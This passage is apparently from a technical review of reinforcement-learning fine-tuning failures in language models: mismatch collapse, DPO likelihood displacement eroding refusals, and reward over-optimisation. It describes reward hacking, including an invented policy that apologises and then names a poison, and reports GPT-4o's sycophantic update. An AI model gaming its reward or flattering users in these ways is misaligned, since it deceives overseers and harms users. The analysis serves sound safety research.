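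The VeXact researchers came closest to the mismatch-free run by capping token weights and rejecting answers with too much accumulated mismatch. Zhang and colleagues found that capping token weights prevented collapse, while most other corrections only delayed it. Some of the delayed runs then failed more completely than the uncorrected one. Switching to FP16, a more precise number format, did not prevent the collapse in their experiment.

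Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examined where the cap should go. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks handle a token, and this produces occasional very large mismatches. The weight can be written as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

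where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If e^ε is 3, a token with a p of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, but one with a p of 0.99 gets only 1.02. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on tokens the policy is unsure about, even when the numerical error is no larger there. Yu and colleagues instead limit e^ε, which gives confident tokens a tighter cap.

They trained three models on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds each. For the oldest, Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was:

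| Treatment of the mismatch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9% |
| No correction | 31.0% |
| Full weights, no cap | 32.5% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8% |
| The same cap plus a lower limit on weights | 6.0% |

The uncorrected runs ended slightly above the starting model, as did those for the other two models. Mismatch therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, even in mixture-of-experts models. The two worst results came from runs with corrections. A cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as the confidence-dependent cap but destroyed most of the model's ability, with large differences between seeds.

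Training length may explain part of the contrast with the other papers, because a correction that makes little difference in a short run could still matter in a longer one. Yu and colleagues measured a trained model at step 86, whereas the declines with vLLM and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment began around steps 280 and 300. Grade-school problems also need shorter solutions than competition problems.

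### Changes in prompts and random seeds

PPO runs can also produce very different results without any visible failure. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports results from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO on two prompt sets. One came from a general collection, and the other replaced part of that collection with mathematics and coding prompts. The change lowered the average score across all tests from 65.8 to 58.9, below the model's score of 61.3 before PPO. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, even though the new prompts included more mathematics. The safety score changed little, from 91.8 to 91.0.

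The same change lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points, so the prompts alone don't explain the large drop. The drop may have come from how the prompts interacted with the newer model and its reward model, or from an unlucky run. One result per setting isn't enough to tell which.

Liang and colleagues repeated PPO and DPO with three seeds each on safety data. They subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights and compared the direction of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for models trained to be harmless and for models trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed:

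| Weight change compared across seeds | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards harmlessness | 0.998 | 0.896 |
| Training towards harmfulness | 0.998 | 0.877 |
| Difference between the two trained models | 0.999 | 0.208 |

The figure of 0.208 compares what remains after subtracting the harmful PPO model from the harmless one, which removes everything the two had in common. Before subtraction, the changes in the harmless PPO models had a similarity of 0.896. The low similarity after subtraction suggests that the harmless and harmful PPO runs moved the weights largely in the same direction despite their opposite goals, so much of the remainder varied with the seed. The results for helpfulness followed the same pattern, with PPO similarities of 0.925, 0.874 and 0.257.

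PPO varies more than DPO by this measure, which is unsurprising because a new seed changes the answers PPO trains on, while DPO always trains on the same pairs. Liang and colleagues also suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. But the similarity figures compare only the models' weights. Two models with different weights can refuse the same requests, so the figures don't show how much the safety rate or the over-refusal rate changed from seed to seed.

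### Collapse in safety training itself

The runs on safety data look more stable than those on mathematics. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a Llama-2-7B model on prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset of potentially harmful requests. The model's safety rate rose from 41.6% to 99.5%, and its answers also became more helpful. However, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation result, so these figures would not show a later collapse.

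Collapses of this kind may be less common when answers are short. Xu and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens in safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 in mathematics. If answers reached those limits, the worst-case gradient error from mismatch would be about 1,000 times as large for the longer ones. Safety training loses some of this advantage when developers train a model to reason at length before deciding whether to refuse. It also relies on learned reward models and judges, whose errors add noise that a program checking mathematics doesn't.

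A collapse may also be harder to notice in safety training than in mathematics, where broken text earns no reward. A judge may count broken text as safe because it contains no instructions for poisoning a dog, so the safety rate can stay high while the model becomes useless. Testing each checkpoint on harmless requests as well, such as the question about garden plants, would expose the failure.

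## How DPO can make a safe answer less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall even as the policy becomes less likely to write the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In their experiments, training meant only to teach refusals made two models refuse much less often.

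### What the loss permits

Likelihood displacement has occurred if training has lowered the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers has fallen:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here D is the set of preference pairs. The same comparison for a single pair shows whether that pair's preferred answer has been displaced.

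In the earlier worked example with a beta of 0.1, the refusal's log-probability rose by 2 and the harmful answer's fell by 3, which gave a margin of 0.5. If they instead fell by 4 and 9, respectively, the difference would still be 5, so the margin and the loss would be the same. But the refusal would become about 55 times less likely, instead of about seven times more likely. If the refusal started at 20% and the harmful answer at 79%, these falls would leave them at about 0.4% and 0.01%. Answers outside the pair, which started with 1% of the probability, would end with more than 99%.

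The effect on safety depends on which answers gain that probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Benign displacement is easy to produce because any one wording of a refusal is unlikely to begin with. If each token of a 30-token refusal has a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 0.1%. That wording could lose nearly all its probability without changing the refusal rate, as long as other refusals gained what it lost.

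### Training on one prompt

Other researchers had already seen preferred answers lose probability during training. They had suggested several causes, including too small a model, interference between training examples, and the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs a complicated setting at all. They used statements that a model answers with one token, such as "Yes" or "No", to show whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs:

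| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
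| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless tokens such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning, so training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes".

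These shifts can be temporary. In seven of ten Gemma-2B runs without the SFT stage, "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens by step 5, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25 it was no longer among the top three, and "No" had gained an average of 0.94 across all ten runs. The outcome can therefore depend on when training stops. Still, the tests show that displacement can occur with a small dataset and short answers, with or without SFT.

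### When training on refusals lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried DPO on a realistic safety task. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The researchers trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

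More than 70% of the preference pairs contained two refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. One training prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama wrote two nearly identical refusals before training, but after training on that pair along with the others, it wrote the email.

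The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. A preference for helpfulness can't explain this drop, because the data contained no harmless requests and never ranked compliance above refusal. Selecting answers with the reward model doesn't explain it either, since choosing at random between answers of the same type gave similar results.

The researchers also trained each model on the pairs with two refusals alone, and separately on the pairs in which both answers complied. The refusal rate fell both times, so the two-refusal pairs were not the only cause. It fell with the complying pairs even though making two harmful answers less likely might have been expected to make refusals more likely.

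Both models are small, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement always has this effect. They note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign. Many safety datasets pair a refusal with a harmful answer, which carries less risk. The risk grows when developers build pairs from the answers of a model that is already fairly safe, as in repeated rounds of DPO. If a model refuses 95% of the time and writes two independent answers per prompt, at least 90% of the pairs contain two refusals.

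### How similar answers cause displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, called its unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results to get the token's score, and the scores determine the tokens' probabilities. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' scores by moving the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

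If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, which may be the very meaning that training should preserve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first number in each unembedding measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is. "No" minus "Never" is then (2, 1) − (3, −1), or (−1, 2). Moving the hidden embedding by half that amount has these effects:

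| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (2, 1) | 0 | 60% | 44% |
| "Never" | (3, −1) | −2.5 | 30% | 2% |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | +2 | 10% | 54% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. Measurements on real models fit this account. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so moving the hidden state along this difference does little to raise the logit of "No".

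For longer answers, Razin and colleagues prove that displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. From this result they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

The terms h^w and h^l are the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred and the rejected answer. The angle brackets mean that two lists are multiplied number by number and the results added. The last term does this with the preferred answer's summed embeddings and themselves. A higher score means the answers are more similar and predicts more displacement. For example, if the preferred answer is a refusal whose embeddings sum to (4, 1) and the rejected answer is another refusal whose embeddings sum to (5, 1), the score is 21 − 17 = 4. If the rejected answer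 is instead harmful and its embeddings sum to (1, 4), the score is 8 − 17 = −9.

The theory treats each hidden embedding as a vector that training can adjust freely, but in a real network all the embeddings depend on shared parameters. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and describes only the change at one instant, not over a whole run. The exact formula weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, but the CHES score sets all of these to 1 because most were positive in the models tested. The theory gives no simple rule for which long answers will gain probability, so a high score suggests displacement is likely but doesn't indicate whether it will be harmful.

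Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

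### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have found the same fall in other kinds of data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked 500 training examples in which one program was better than another. DPO lowered the average log-probability of both programs, even when it followed SFT. SFT alone raised the average log-probability of the preferred program. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem for DPO and similar methods.

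There is less evidence on refusals. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied DPO to Arabic-capable models that had already gone through safety SFT. DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts in three models and raised it in one. In ALLaM-7B, refusals fell from 92.3% to 88.1% on harmful prompts but only from 16.5% to 16.3% on harmless ones, so the model became less safe with almost no gain in helpfulness. In Llama-3-8B, refusals on harmful prompts rose from 92.8% to 96.2%.

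Displacement could explain the three drops, but Zbib and colleagues didn't measure the probabilities of the preferred answers. Half of their pairs also ranked a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal, which directly lowers the probability of refusals. For harmful prompts, each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, and pairs of this kind should cause less displacement.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. The main rival explanation is the "squeezing effect", which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses to explain why preferred answers lose probability late in DPO. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last one. The scores of the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely answer gains most. After one large step the probabilities are about 78%, 22% and 0.2%, so the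 second answer has become less likely even though training didn't push it down directly.

But DPO also pushes up the preferred answer's probability. If the second answer above is the preferred one, an equally strong upward push takes it to about 53%. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden embeddings, this upward push always keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. So squeezing alone can't explain their single-prompt results. It could still contribute in longer answers, where the two pushes act after different opening words and may not cancel out.

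*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability. DPO gives pairs with such answers little weight, but the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability can still be too strong. On this account, the cause is an uncontrolled gradient rather than preference learning itself.

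Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, and suggests that this "semantic spillover" is a cause of displacement. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory, in which extra training examples can make displacement worse. Their single-prompt tests show only that displacement can occur without such interference.

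Another argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues, is that a fall is inevitable. If the preferred answers are typical samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

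Any change to the policy then lowers the average. This is mathematically correct, but preferred answers are selected from the samples or come from another source, so it need not hold for them. Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers gain probability in several experiments, so a fall isn't inevitable in practice.

### Choosing different pairs

The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They adjusted the score for length, because otherwise a long rejected answer raises it. They also tried adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, and training on "gold" answers that came from various models and that people had labelled. The table shows the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability:

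| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Prevented the drop |
| DPO on gold answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Prevented the drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred answers still lost much of their probability. The displaced probability presumably went to differently worded refusals. Developers therefore can't judge safety from the preferred answers' log-probability alone. They have to sample new answers and count the refusals.

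The SFT term may have done less well because some preferred answers were harmful. When both answers to a prompt complied with a harmful request, the term would have made the better-written one more likely.

Filtering discards most of the pairs, however. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so a developer could get much of the benefit by collecting more pairs of that kind.

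Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. They treat a pair as more difficult when its two answers have closer quality ratings. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs, the sets with smaller rating gaps gave worse results on a test of general chat. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a clear gap, then SFT to the preferred answers from the rest. It beat DPO and several variants on three chat tests.

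To use this approach in safety training, a developer would first have to remove every pair without a safe answer. Otherwise, if two harmful answers had nearly equal ratings, SFT would teach the model to imitate one of them.

### Changing the loss

Switching from DPO to IPO doesn't solve the problem. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but both can become less likely as the model reaches that gap. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the preferred answers lost even more log-probability with IPO than with DPO, 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, and refusals dropped as well.

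Other changes weaken the push against the rejected answer. *MaPPO* does so for the whole answer, using prior knowledge about the quality of the two answers. Dutulescu and colleagues do it token by token in GAW-PO. For each rejected token, they calculate how training would change the model's parameters to make that token more likely, and compare this with the change that would favour the preferred answers. If the two changes point the same way, penalising the token would also harm the preferred answers, so it gets a smaller weight:

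$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Here, s_t measures how closely the two changes agree. When a rejected solution to a mathematics problem contains correct arithmetic and one mistake, the penalty falls mostly on the mistake. In training that started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and used about 209,000 pairs, GAW-PO scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

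The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO penalises all rejected tokens less than DPO does. Some of the gain could come from this lower overall penalty rather than from the choice of tokens. The tests didn't cover safety, but judging by the arithmetic, GAW-PO may help when both answers in a pair are refusals. If both begin with "I can't help with", DPO raises and lowers the probability of those words by the same amount, so the effects cancel. GAW-PO lowers it by less, so the shared opening becomes more likely. The same would happen to "Here's how" in a pair of harmful answers.

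A more basic change replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) identifies which other measures of distance from the reference model keep the training problem solvable and resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* instead uses ambiguous pairs only as hints about which direction improves the policy, without applying a margin loss to them.

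Of these remedies, filtering and the SFT term have the most direct evidence in safety training, because Razin and colleagues tested them on refusals. The SFT term is easier to add to an existing DPO run and needs no extra data, provided every preferred answer is safe.

### Whether GRPO has the same problem

GRPO also pushes down some of the answers it samples. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a related effect in mathematics, where correct answers gain very little probability or even lose some. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. They sampled eight answers to each question, made one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely on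 a substantial share of questions. When they removed the push against wrong answers, the correct ones usually gained much more probability.

The problem was worst when wrong answers were nearly right. One question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly and took the right steps, but left out 29 at the end and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token of that answer, including the steps it shared with correct ones.

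The penalties also help the policy learn, so removing them all is not the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% accuracy on five mathematics tests with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% without the penalties. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that resembled parts of correct answers raised its accuracy to 41.9%. The same method raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 33.9% to 36.3%.

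*ANCORA* (2026) adds that GRPO samples only a few of the many possible wrong answers. It applies the entire penalty to those few instead of spreading it over all wrong answers, and correct answers that resemble the sampled ones also become less likely.

In longer tasks, the effect may contribute to training collapse. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, correct answers became less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, their probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and the run collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a correct search, which GRPO penalised along with the rest of the attempt.

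Their remedy penalizes updates that make a good action less likely, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible. It prevented collapse in all four models, each of which had collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering tests, compared with a best of 0.350 under ordinary GRPO before it collapsed. The result supports the link between falling probabilities and collapse, but the penalty also limits how far each update can move the policy, which could help in other ways.

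PPO was more stable than GRPO on such search tasks and scored 0.431 with the same base model. One likely reason is that its value model can give a correct first search a positive advantage even if the final answer is wrong.

The risk that GRPO makes refusals less likely depends on the reward. If a judge scores refusals 1 and harmful answers 0, GRPO never has to make one refusal less likely in favour of another. A reward model with continuous scores ranks near-identical refusals, which recreates the kind of pairs that caused trouble in DPO. However, if harmful answers then became more likely, GRPO would start to sample them, and the reward model could give them low scores.

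## When the model exploits the reward

When a policy exploits the reward, the training run looks healthy, unlike a run that collapses. The score keeps rising and the text stays fluent while the answers get worse by the standard the developers care about. Over-optimisation means raising the measured reward past the point where true quality stops improving. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well but that the developers didn't want. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

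Suppose the safe answers in the training labels usually apologised, and the reward model now scores any apologetic answer as safe. Asked how to poison the neighbour's dog, the policy might say how sorry it is about the barking and then name a poison. With invented numbers, let the reference model refuse 60% of the time, give the harmful answer bluntly 39% of the time and give it with an apology 1% of the time. The reward model scores these 1.5, −0.5 and 2. The formula for the best policy, from the derivation of DPO, then gives:

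| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.73 | 0 | 60% |
| Best policy, beta 1 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 90% |
| Best policy, beta 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 95% |
| Best policy, beta 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Best policy, beta 0.1 | 1.86 | 2.83 | 29% |

Optimisation helps at first, because the reward model correctly scores a refusal above a blunt harmful answer. Once few blunt answers remain, the model being trained can raise its score only by apologising and complying. A developer who looked only at the reward would pick the last row.

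### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximise a proxy's score. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores were not used to train the policy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

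The gold score fitted this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, π_init, and d measures the distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues call the fitted constants a and b α and β, but their β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The constant a determines the early rise and is smaller than the proxy's own slope because part of any gain in proxy score is noise. The constant b determines the downturn, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on.

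Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 with a gain of 1.8, and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to a divergence of about 106 and raises the gain to 3.1, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more optimisation. The formula is only an empirical fit, though a good one, and it can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

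Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the choice of an answer as picking the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

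$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving further brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. By the formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons allows about twice the divergence but only 1.4 times the gain.

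This doesn't translate into a KL limit for a PPO run, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO diverges far more from the initial model than such selection does for the same gain, so the same K isn't comparable between the two methods.

### Does DPO escape because it has no reward model?

The case for thinking so has three premises:

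1. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy exploits errors in a learned reward.
2. The policy finds those errors by writing new answers and having the reward model score them.
3. DPO trains no reward model and samples no answers.

DPO could not over-optimise if all three held, but the third is true only of a separate reward network. DPO still learns an implied reward, from the same pairs and with the same loss used to train a reward model. If the safe answers in those pairs usually contain apologies, the implied reward, like a reward model, can come to favour apologies.

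In PPO, an error in the reward does no harm until the policy samples an answer that benefits from it, whereas in DPO the policy itself defines the implied reward, so any error in that reward already affects what the policy writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other the reverse. Splitting the probability evenly between answers 1 and 2 minimises DPO's loss, but so does giving all of it to answer 3, which neither label includes.

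"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" measured over-optimisation in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on about 92,000 pairs of summaries using DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC, each with seven values of beta. GPT-4 judged their summaries against the dataset's own. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With weak regularisation (low beta), most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or none with IPO.

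Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the formula's fit doesn't show that the same mechanism was at work. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was closely related to the win rate, so these training metrics were of little use for detecting a decline.

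Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that "reward hacking" is a looser term for DPO, because DPO has no separate score to monitor. Some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting or likelihood displacement. In their runs, win rates improved as the preferred summaries began to lose probability, and got worse only when that probability fell further.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern in newer models. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate on general instructions rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped clearly. These studies measured preference for summaries and chat answers, so they show that DPO can over-optimise, but not how soon a refusal rate would peak.

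Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's restraint weakens. Let ρ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

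The second term rewards a wider gap, and the third limits it. If the current policy had written both answers, the third term would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. But DPO's answers come from a fixed dataset, so the match is good only while the policy resembles the model that wrote them, and the third term becomes a less reliable limit as the policy moves away from that model.

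### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

PPO measures the divergence on its own samples, so its penalty doesn't weaken in this way. But a small KL divergence doesn't rule out substantial exploitation of the reward, because the reported figure is an average over prompts and can be small even if the model has changed a lot on a few of them.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about poisoning an animal. The reference model refuses it 99% of the time and gives the apologetic harmful answer the other 1%. If the trained policy always gives the harmful answer, the divergence on that prompt is log(1/0.01), or 4.6. Averaged over all the prompts, this adds less than 0.005, which is too little to notice in a run with a total divergence of 10.

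The penalty is as strong on rare prompts as on common ones, because averaging dilutes the reward and the penalty by the same factor. It fails here because beta is too low. With a beta of 0.05, always giving the harmful answer incurs a penalty of 0.23 and raises the score from about 1.5 to 2. The best policy under the shared objective then gives the harmful answer more than 99% of the time. A beta of 0.5 would keep that rate to about 3%, but would also slow useful learning on every other prompt. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

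Gao and colleagues' experiments with the penalty point to the same conclusion. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had about the same gold score as those trained without one, but a higher proxy score. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the run sooner would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can limit over-optimisation only by restricting how far the policy moves.

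### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A flawed reward affected ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model at the time, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Such sycophancy can be a safety problem even when the model refuses every request it should. For example, it could make someone angrier about a neighbour's dog without naming a poison that would kill it.

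The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

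In the usual checks, the model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because the other results were good. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers at the time.

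The case is weak evidence about PPO, because OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals but doesn't name the algorithm, and it changed several things at once without publishing a comparison. DPO trained on pairs built from the same ratings could have learned the same bias. OpenAI also didn't publish a curve of quality against divergence, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. The clearest lesson is about choosing and weighting rewards, a problem that Gao and colleagues' setup excludes by design because their gold model is correct by definition.

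### Defences and their costs

Early stopping is the simplest defence and even saves computation, provided the developer can tell when to stop. DPO's validation loss is a poor guide. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was worse than the best one available. Developers can instead judge the answers that each checkpoint generates, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they saved checkpoints within a single pass and tested each on 256 prompts. Barla and colleagues are therefore wrong to rule out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can monitor the quality of generated answers during training. This monitoring adds the work of generating and judging answers, and the judge must not share the reward's faults.

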